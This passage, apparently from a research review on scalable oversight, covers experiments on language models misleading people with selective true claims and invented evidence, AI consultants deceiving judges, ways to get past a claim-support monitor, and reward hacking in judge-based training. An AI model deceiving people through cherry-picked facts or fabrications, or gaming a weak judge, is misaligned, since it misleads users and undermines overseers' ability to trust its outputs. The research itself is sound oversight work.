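Costello and colleagues suggest that the model misled people by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims next to each other so that they implied something false. The experiment does not fully isolate this cause, because the fact-checker still rated 5.9% of the model's claims false. However, belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 5.1 points in the third experiment and by more than 10 in each of the first two. The researchers had not planned this comparison,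 but it counts against the idea that the few remaining false claims caused the whole effect.

The participants were poor at spotting a misleading advocate. In the first experiment, they judged the model that promoted the theories to be about as unbiased as the one that argued against them, and they thought its arguments were stronger. They had chosen theories they already found partly credible, which may have made them more receptive to the case in favour.

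A fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude had the largest effect even though only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that lying is unnecessary. Since none of the four had to keep to accurate claims, the experiment also doesn't show how well newer models can mislead using only accurate claims.

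### Corrections after the conversation

After the final belief rating, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the model had misled them, then had a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

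These results show that a correction given after false evidence can undo its effect, at least when it follows immediately. It is less clear that they apply to selective quotation. A corrector can point out that a fact was invented, but when the quoted statement is true, the corrector can only supply the missing context. The participants also learned that the model had deceived them, which could have lowered their belief before they read any rebuttals.

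The conditions also favored the correction because the model that had promoted the theory could not reply. The correction was therefore itself an unopposed account. In a debate, the advocate for the wrong answer can dispute the missing context or reinterpret it, as the writer defending the bounty hunters did in the dispute about the alien ship.

### True posts and unsupported rumours

Other people's selection of evidence can also mislead language models that summarize news or search results. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models collections of social media posts about six news events, including the Germanwings crash and the siege of a café in Sydney. Each post was consistent with the factual record, but together the posts in each collection suggested a rumour that was false or unverified.

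Each model first reported what it had concluded from the posts. It then saw the rumour and had to decide whether the posts supported it. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. In the Sydney case, the posts described hostages and mentioned a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although nothing in the posts indicated that all 13 were hostages.

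The models were often both confident and wrong. Hu and colleagues counted the runs in which a model gave its first report a confidence of at least 80% and then accepted the rumour. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, these made up at least half of the runs.

All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are very small, so current models may do better. A careful reader could have rejected these rumours without further information, for example by noticing that the posts about Sydney never connected the count to the hostages. A damaging omission from a long text can be harder to detect, because what remains may look like complete proof.

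### More reviewers of the same selection

Hu and colleagues tried two ordinary safeguards, a vote and a review. For the vote, they ran each model five times and counted a rumour as accepted only if at least three runs accepted it. The acceptance rate remained between 59.6% and 75.0%.

This is unsurprising, because a majority vote improves accuracy only when the individual voters are right more than half of the time. If five readers each had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, the majority would accept it 84% of the time. The observed rates were closer to those of a single reader, probably because the five runs tended to accept the same rumours. When votes overlap in this way, adding more of them neither raises nor lowers accuracy much.

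For the review, a separate model read the original posts and the five reports, including the readers' reasons and stated confidence, and made the final decision. It sometimes caught a mistake, such as a rumour about the religion of the suspect in an Ottawa shooting, which it rejected although four of the five readers had accepted it. But it still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. The reviewer was a small model, and the five reports it saw often agreed. None of the five readers was told to argue against the rumour.

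Adding reviewers helps when the mistake is visible in the material and some of them are likely to notice it, but they cannot recover what the selection left out. If ten people read only "In her first year her work was brilliant" from the letter of reference, all ten may form a high opinion of the candidate. Their agreement adds little to one person's opinion because they all read the same extract. One person with the whole letter could show them what was left out by quoting the next sentence.

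### A monitor that checks for direct support

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns readers when posts strongly promote a claim but none of them establishes it. In their example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but don't establish it. An accurate official notice of the closure would be enough to establish the claim. A language model labels each post according to whether the post, if true, would establish the claim.

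The test used 158 rumours and 80 true claims. The monitor improved four models' accuracy in deciding which claims to accept by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. The gains were 5.6 to 13.7 points on a second set of posts with fictional names.

But readers in the monitor condition could also answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour and incorrect for a true claim. Hu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the warning from that of this extra option. There were also nearly twice as many rumours as true claims, so a reader who accepted nothing would have been right 66% of the time. The models' accuracy with the monitor was between 68% and 77% on the posts with fictional names, and lower on the original posts. The models therefore did much better than they had without the monitor, but only modestly better than a reader who accepted nothing.

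The monitor also often fails to recognize good evidence. It found a post that directly established the claim in only 39% of the collections about true claims, compared with 6% of those about rumours. Some true claims can be supported only by combining several posts, which the monitor does not do. For example, a reader has to compare altitude readings from different times to tell that an aircraft descended rapidly.

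Selective quotation can get past such a monitor. An airport might announce that it has closed and, an hour later, that it has reopened. A collection that includes only the first notice directly supports the claim that the airport is closed. The monitor would have no grounds for a warning, because the first notice is genuine and the second is missing from the collection.

### An opponent who can add to the selection

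An opponent could quote the second notice. Unlike another reviewer, who can only find faults in the evidence presented, an opponent can also add to that evidence. As in the formal models, this depends on the opponent having access to the whole source, which here means all the posts.

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some reason to expect that added context would help. They used six models whose answer probabilities were available, and identified the post that most increased the probability a model assigned to a rumour being true. Removing that post from the misleading collection changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of collections, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random.

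They then inserted the same kind of post, which had helped to mislead a model in another setting, into 349 collections of ordinary reports about the same event. On average, this multiplied the odds that a model would accept the rumour by only about 1.08, which would raise a probability of 50% to 52%. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiment did not test a correction, because the ordinary reports replaced the misleading collection. An opponent in a debate would have to add those reports while the reader could still see the misleading posts, and possibly while another advocate defended those posts. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Costello and colleagues tested such an opponent. Even if the opponent succeeded, debaters could still choose which truths to convey on the way to a correct verdict, as Holland and colleagues describe.

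## Experiments with human advocates and a hidden text

In 2022 and 2023, Samuel Bowman's group at New York University ran three experiments in which a judge heard from people defending opposite answers to questions about stories from QuALITY. In the first two, the judges could look at the story, and the arguments did not help them. In the third, the judges could not see the story and were right more often with two opposing advocates than with one.

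### Judges who could skim the story

The first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used 14 experienced freelance writers. A writer read the whole story, defended one of two answers in at most 500 characters, and picked one to three passages of up to 250 characters as evidence. For each judge who chose their answer, writers earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect.

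The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the full story. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the passages that the writers on both sides had picked, and could click on a passage to go to its place in the story. In the last condition they saw the passages and the arguments.

The researchers chose each wrong answer because it had tempted people who skimmed the story, people who read it carefully, or both. Accuracy varied slightly depending on which readers the answer had tempted.

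| What the judge saw | Wrong answer tempted both groups | Tempted skimmers only | Tempted careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and passages | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, passages and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The passages raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments reduced that gain. Each writer's selection was partisan, but the judge had both selections and could click any quotation to read the text around it. This is already a fair defence against selective quotation, even without arguments.

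The amount of evidence also swayed the judges. When they could read the arguments, each additional passage made them 4.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Ignoring the arguments protects a judge from dishonest writers, but the judge also misses anything useful an honest writer says.

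Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the two writers worked independently, so neither could point out what was wrong with the other's case. Their two-turn study, the source of the dispute about the alien ship, therefore added a written reply to each argument. This time they kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered after the opening arguments and again after the replies, and they could abstain. For comparison, they also judged questions with the story and the quoted passages but no arguments.

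Under the simpler of the two bonus schemes, answering paid off for a judge who was at least 60% sure. The stricter scheme raised that threshold to 75%.

| Bonus scheme | What the judge saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Passages | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple | Passages, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strict | Passages | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
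| Strict | Passages, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who had read only the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time, so adding the replies did not improve accuracy. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was large enough to rule out chance.

Bad writing does not seem to explain the result. Parrish and colleagues reread four of the stories and graded every argument and reply against the best case they could think of. The averages were all above 7 out of 10, and replies for the correct answer scored highest. About 90% of those replies, and 85% of the replies for the incorrect answer, responded directly to the opposing argument. The graders noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement. An opponent can't settle a question like that by quoting a missing passage.

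### A story that only the advocates could read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and ran debates and consultancies under the rules described earlier. They used only questions that careful readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough. The judges started out ignorant of the answers, with opening probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

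The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They learned the correct answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about the project, described students coming in for several hours a week over several months. The participants had far more practice at judging than the crowdworkers of 2022.

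The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.04), which is weak evidence if a single experiment is meant to settle the question. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published percentages, runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points. If the judges had been wrong in one more debate, *p* would have been above the customary 0.05.

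Some of the official answers were doubtful, so even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the official answers to estimate a maximum score of about 92.5%. Debate achieved 80% of the possible improvement from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to that maximum, and consultancy achieved 56%.

Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. They could not have reached 50% by refusing to quote anything, because the judge knew which answer they were defending and would have taken the refusal as an admission. If there were equal numbers of correct and incorrect consultants, judges must have accepted the correct ones about 88% of the time. So the judges were less trusting than the judge in the formal models, but they were not very good at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones.

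Having an opponent cut the incorrect advocate's success rate from 40% to 16%. The correct advocate seems to have gained nothing from an opponent, winning 84% of debates and about 88% of consultancies. The whole advantage of debate therefore came from sessions in which a lone expert would have argued for the wrong answer. At these rates, consultancy would have matched debate's accuracy if the consultant had been right about 86% of the time, provided that judges stayed equally suspicious.

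### More quotation and more mistakes

Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story. The two debaters together quoted an average of 362 new characters per round, compared with 402 for the consultant, and debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. By the end, the debaters had revealed 3.5% of the story, a little under 1,000 characters, whereas the consultant had revealed 5.8%, or about 1,600 characters.

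Michael and colleagues think consultants quote so much because judges have no reason to trust their claims, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility if the opponent doesn't refute it. Debaters also wrote more in total, 1,319 characters per round compared with 1,004 for consultants, so explanation made up a larger share of what the judge read.

But quantity also means little when the person choosing the quotations wants to hide something. To get around this, the judges advised one another in feedback sessions to ask for the lines on either side of a quotation, or for parts of the story that the consultant had not touched. The consultants learned that they could answer a request for contrary evidence by saying there was none. When Michael and colleagues sorted the judges' mistakes by cause, the most common cause in consultancies was failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

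The paper prints a debate and a consultancy on the same question, chosen because the judge answered correctly after the debate and incorrectly after the consultancy. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own operation, and the incorrect one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Pashkov's statement to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," seems to strongly support the incorrect answer.

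In the debate, the advocate for the correct answer quoted from much later in the story, when the Cubans are under arrest and complain that they were "framed by a fat little Russian." The judge, who then put 70% on the wrong answer, asked whether that meant Pashkov. The advocate cited a line in which Pashkov gives his hospital gown size as short and fat, and then the passage in which he drops an invoice stolen from the Cubans into a stolen car. The opponent did not contest any of this. After three rounds the judge put 99% on the correct answer.

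The consultancy took eleven rounds. The consultant, defending the wrong answer, gave the judge nearly the whole conversation between Pashkov and the Cubans, including the line in which he pockets their invoice. The judge had no way of knowing that the invoice mattered, because the consultant never mentioned the stolen car. When the judge asked what someone might say for the other answer, the consultant quoted the report of the Cubans' arrest but stopped just before their complaint about being framed. The judge also asked for and got the first and last 500 characters of the story, but neither extract was relevant to the question. In the end the judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence, but still put 60% on the wrong answer.

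One pair of transcripts isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but it shows why asking for more text is a poor substitute for an opponent. The judge had to guess where in a long story the missing passage was, while the opposing debater already knew.

### How much the judges' confidence was worth

Michael and colleagues compared the judges' stated confidence with how often they were right, because a judge who makes mistakes is much less dangerous if they know when to doubt themselves. The average gap was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. At confidence levels below 90%, judges of debates tended to be too cautious and judges of consultancies too sure of themselves. Hearing one side also made the students who read about the union representative's arrest too sure of themselves, although the effect was much smaller. Khan and colleagues later found that people judging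 debates between language models were too cautious, like the judges in Michael's debates.

Judges who were nearly certain were overconfident under both procedures. When judges ended a debate at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman found this worrying because after months of practice the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

Consultancy looks worse by score than by accuracy. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1, so judges in consultancies would have had a better average if they had always done that. Confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds lowered their average. If they had put 74% on their chosen answer every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty.

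### GPT-4 in the advocates' seats

The same human judges also evaluated arguments by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

GPT-4 was a poor advocate. In debates, its two copies together quoted 127 new characters per round, about a third as many as human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. Judges rated it well below people at engaging with the opponent's points. As a consultant, it was even worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the correct one. Judges found that asking it for a summary of the story, or about the other answer, often revealed that it was lying.

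A consultant like that left an opponent little to expose. Michael and colleagues predicted that debate would outperform consultancy once models became more persuasive, and some evidence for this came within a few months. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used stronger AI advocates, and human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies.

### Why 2023 came out differently

The negative results from 2022 and the positive result from 2023 are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The 2022 studies compared judges who had arguments and passages from both sides with judges who had only the passages. The second group therefore already had quotations chosen to support each answer, which are a large part of what an opponent contributes. The 2023 experiment compared judges who heard two advocates with judges who heard only one, and no group saw quotations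 from both sides without arguments. A second advocate may be very useful when judges would otherwise hear only one, even if arguments add little once judges have evidence from both sides.

Whether debate helps also depends on the judges' access to the story. In 2022, judges were right about 70% of the time before reading any argument, and they may have paid the arguments little attention because skimming the story seemed more reliable. Elasky and Nakasako, two AI researchers summarizing experiments with language models, similarly report that debate looks promising when the judge depends on quotations but loses its advantage when the judge can read everything.

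Partial access might even do harm. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about an invented world. A third copy judged without seeing the description of that world, but in some conditions it could ask yes-or-no questions about it. With no questions, the judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates. With two questions the rate rose to 9.4%, and with twenty it fell to zero, although only 39 debates had that many. In about 60% of the cases where checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the model answering the questions had rejected a true claim by the honest debater, which is mostly a fault in the set-up. In the rest, the judge had confirmed something true but irrelevant and given the dishonest debater credit for it. A person with 90 seconds to skim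 a story could easily make the same mistake, though nobody has tested this on people.

Michael and colleagues also point out that their debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent might expose them, whereas the 2022 writers knew the exchange would end after one reply. Their judges could also question the debaters, as the judge of *The Cool War* did to good effect. Including the months of training, at least four things changed at once. No experiment here varied them one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

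### Weak points of the 2023 experiment

The timing is probably the most serious problem. Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but began consultancies only in June. By then the judges were experienced with debates but still learning how to question a consultant, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is. But their practice at weighing quotations should have helped them in the later sessions. The participants also changed over those months. After adjustment for who was judging, the difference between debate and consultancy was still statistically significant, but barely (*p* = 0.0487), and that adjustment does not remove the effect of practice.

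With 19 participants, a few individuals can change the result substantially. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, while everyone else got about 80% right. Six participants were also on the research team and knew what the experiment was testing. Several questions came from the same story and some came up in more than one debate, but the main significance test treats every session as independent. Michael and colleagues checked whether particular stories or questions largely determined the verdicts and found little sign that they did.

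All the texts were short works of science fiction. Bowman points out that a long enough debate about one of them would end with the debaters quoting the entire story, and the judge could then ignore them and read it. Debaters couldn't quote all of a large archive, and a lone consultant could more easily conceal a damaging passage in one. But the debaters might also miss that passage, so the advantage of debate could grow or shrink with the size of the source.

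Debaters defending wrong answers won only 16% of the time, but they may have missed strategies that a better liar would have found. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their transcripts can't rule this out, because someone would have to invent a better strategy and then guess whether it would have fooled the judge.

Finally, the judges had no strong feelings about why Pashkov sold ammunition to the Cubans. Two later studies used AI advocates and tested human judges on subjects where they already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate about disputed factual claims, and did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments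 before and after they heard the advocates. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group had started below 50%, so part of its rise could have come from people merely losing confidence in a wrong first answer. Carro and colleagues also gave their advocates no hidden text to quote from, so their result is evidence about changing people's minds but only indirect evidence about exposing selective quotation.

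## Experiments with AI advocates

In 2023 GPT-4 argued so poorly that an opponent had little to expose. Stronger models and better instructions improved the arguments within months. AI advocates made new experiments possible because they can argue over hundreds of questions at little cost. Researchers can make them more or less persuasive and measure how the judge's accuracy changes.

### Language models argue over a hidden story

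Khan and colleagues kept the story hidden from the judge and had software check the quotations, as in the 2023 experiment. The advocates were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Sessions lasted three rounds, and a consultant could write as much as two debaters combined. Unequal limits would have made the comparison unfair, because the model judges tended to favour longer arguments even when they were worse.

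The human judges were 21 people, chosen from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The model judge in the table is GPT-4-Turbo itself, judging without access to the story.

| Judge | Question and answers only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

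The same model scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and reading, and consultancy about 13%.

In some sessions, the human judges could question the advocates after each round; in others, they read a finished transcript. After debates, they were equally accurate either way. This is surprising because the judge of *The Cool War* asked exactly the right question about the fat little Russian. An opponent may already raise most of the points a judge would ask about.

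The human judges' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts on finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

With only 47 questions, a few odd ones could shift the result. But the researchers had spent five weeks on trial rounds with other questions and slightly different rules, and debate beat consultancy in every round that included both. Accuracy in those debates ranged from 86% to 92%. They also tested the model judges on 400 questions, with the same outcome.

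### Picking the most persuasive of sixteen speeches

In these experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each advocate's speech. Another copy of the model, which like the judge had not read the story, estimated which version would best persuade the judge, and only that one went into the transcript. Researchers call this best-of-*N* selection. Nobody told the selecting model which answer was correct, so it selected for persuasiveness rather than truth.

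Khan and colleagues used this and a similar technique to turn four models into 20 debaters of varying skill. The debaters argued against one another and received Elo ratings, as chess players do. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The rating scale set Claude 2.1, a 2023 Anthropic model, at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating of 141, which means it should win about 69% of its debates against Claude 2.1.

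Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers then made each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the two copies were more persuasive.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, led the judge to make more mistakes. If the judge believes a share *a* of the correct consultants and a share *b* of the incorrect ones, accuracy is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. For example, if the judge at first believes 90% of the correct consultants and 60% of the incorrect ones, accuracy is 65%. If selection then raises these shares to 96% and 88%, both kinds of consultant become more persuasive, but accuracy falls to 54% because the correct ones had little room to improve.

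These numbers are invented, but Khan and colleagues did find that incorrect consultants gained more from selection. They point out that companies train their models to be honest, so a model's ordinary attempt to defend a wrong answer is often weak. With 16 attempts, the model has a better chance of deceiving well at least once.

In a debate, the incorrect advocate also picks from 16 speeches, but so does the opponent, who has better material because the story supports the correct answer. In the terms of the formal models, selection seems to have helped advocates expose misleading quotations more than it helped them discredit sound ones.

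The same model did the selecting and the judging. When a different model did the selecting, more persuasive debaters were less clearly linked to a more accurate judge. Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds for people, however. In a side experiment, human judges heard weaker advocates based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. These consultants misled the judges less than GPT-4-Turbo's had, and the debates helped the judges less than GPT-4-Turbo's had.

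### A judge who agrees with almost everyone

Persuasive consultants may have looked especially harmful because the model judge was easy to persuade. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) objected that the judge had agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

A judge that agrees with 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time when half of them defend a wrong answer. Out of 100 consultants, 50 defend a wrong answer, and even if all ten of the judge's refusals fall on those 50, the judge still believes the other 40. The same habit does no harm in a debate, because the judge cannot agree with both sides. Some of the model judge's 22-point gap between debate and consultancy is therefore due more to the judge's tendency to agree than to the merits of debate.

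To remove this bias, Arnesen and colleagues retrained GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts from the two earlier experiments. They tested it on 433 questions, again with hidden stories and verified quotations. The retrained judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 68% after consultancies. The advocates were much smaller models than Khan's, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. But the nine-point gap is close to the ten points that Khan and colleagues found with human judges, who were less easily misled than the model. Nine or ten points is therefore a better estimate than 22 of how much an opponent improves a judge's accuracy.

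Arnesen and colleagues also trained their advocates, whereas Khan and colleagues had only picked the best of several attempts. A model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to write speeches like the one that worked better, as measured by the judge's final confidence. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training the consultants had no clear effect on accuracy. The finding that persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate has therefore held up with an unbiased judge, but the finding that persuasive consultants make the judge less accurate has not.

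Debaters and consultants also learned different habits. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, although this figure varied so much that it was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speeches was repetition. The debaters' skills worked almost as well on another model judge as on the one they had trained with, while the consultants' skills carried over much less. It seems that without an opponent, a model can win by learning one judge's weaknesses and has little reason to show more of the source.

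### Questions with nothing to hide

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, as advocates in debates on nine sets of questions. For three sets, including QuALITY, the advocates had an article that the judge could not see, and a tool checked their quotations. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with no article. The ninth contained questions about images, which the judge could also see.

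Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, so they also compared debate with the same judge answering alone. The table shows the results for questions without images.

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
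| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (about equal) | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When an article was hidden, every judge except the weakest gained from hearing a debate, but no judge did as well as when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, the advocates could add only their reasoning. The strongest judge was the same model as the advocates and could reason just as well alone, while the weakest probably could not follow the arguments.

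The hidden-article results bear directly on selective quotation, but the wrong answer was a random alternative instead of the most tempting one, so the incorrect advocate may have had fewer misleading passages to choose from. Kenton and colleagues also did not reproduce the benefit of selecting persuasive speeches, as picking the best of four made no real difference. Stronger debater models did help the judge, mainly when the article was hidden.

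Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that some of debate's success with hidden texts comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. That would make debate less promising for supervising AI systems that reason better than people. It is hardly a criticism of debate as a check on selective quotation, because the opponent's job is to retrieve the passage that an advocate left out.

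Their own experiments did not involve hidden texts. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge summarized its objections and did less checking than it had without the critic. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. But a judge that stops checking once it hears from a critic would also be a problem with hidden texts, since a quotation that passes the software's test may still be misleading.

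### An adviser who is usually right

Outside experiments, people seldom consult someone who defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore took the sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer the model itself would have chosen, and compared them with debates in which one debater defended the model's choice and the other argued against it. On questions about hidden articles, the model's choice was right 88% of the time.

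On hidden articles, judges were more accurate with the lone consultant than with debate. This fits the 2023 human experiment, in which consultancy would have matched debate's accuracy if the consultant had been right about 86% of the time. When the consultant is nearly always right, the opponent in a debate nearly always argues for a wrong answer and sometimes persuades the judge.

Debate did much better when the model had chosen wrongly. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as easily when wrong as when right, but judges often noticed the mistake when an opponent attacked it. There is therefore more reason to add an opponent if the adviser might occasionally hide a damaging passage. If the adviser is honest and competent, average accuracy may be higher without one.

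The same concern applies to training, where a judge's approval shapes what the model does next. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. When the model presented its solutions unopposed, it soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge's ability to recognize correct ones stayed about the same during training, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

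That result depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. The experiment bears only indirectly on selective quotation, because no text was hidden and there was nothing to quote. It does show that an opponent under pressure to win may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of correcting the other side. An opponent who can bury a sound quotation under objections would not remedy cherry-picking.

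### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans as judges, half of whom shared the scientific mainstream's views about the pandemic and half of whom were sceptical of them. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers used 121 claims and took the correct verdicts from scientific articles.

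GPT-4o played the advocates and had to cite the supplied reference sources in its arguments. The judges recorded an opinion, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then gave a final verdict. Across 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

The average for consultancy obscures two large and opposite effects. The figures below for each kind of consultant come from adding up the published subgroups.

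| What the judge heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant defending the correct verdict | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defending the incorrect verdict | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

When a judge started out right, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer changed the judge's mind about half of the time. Consultants arguing for the right answer helped judges much more than debates did. If judges always reacted this way, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate. The equivalent figure in the 2023 human experiment was much higher, at 86%, partly because the debates in that experiment were better at leading judges to the truth.

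Consultancy also left the judges with misplaced confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Judges with mainstream views were right 71.1% of the time after debates and 55.9% after consultancies, which have no opposing advocate. For sceptical judges the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Although mainstream judges gained more from debate, the data are not enough to establish a difference between the groups.

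The advocates presented conflicting evidence more often when they had an opponent. Two language models labelled the persuasive strategies in the transcripts and found conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases for debaters, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. A selective account leaves out this kind of material, but the labels do not show whether the evidence was accurate or important.

After debates, model judges were about as accurate as human judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human judge's background and beliefs and shared these with the debaters. Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on claims about climate change to see whether the approach worked on another subject.

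As evidence about selective quotation, this study falls between the hidden stories and the mathematics problems. The advocates had sources and could cite them selectively. But the judges already knew a good deal about COVID-19, and the published method mentions citations without describing a word-for-word check like Khan's. A judge could have gone wrong because of an invented fact, a misleading selection or a prior belief, and the accuracy figures do not separate these causes.

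### Unfamiliar technology and well-informed models

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, including mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. They tested 507 people in five versions of the experiment, and each person judged only one case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in speeches of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

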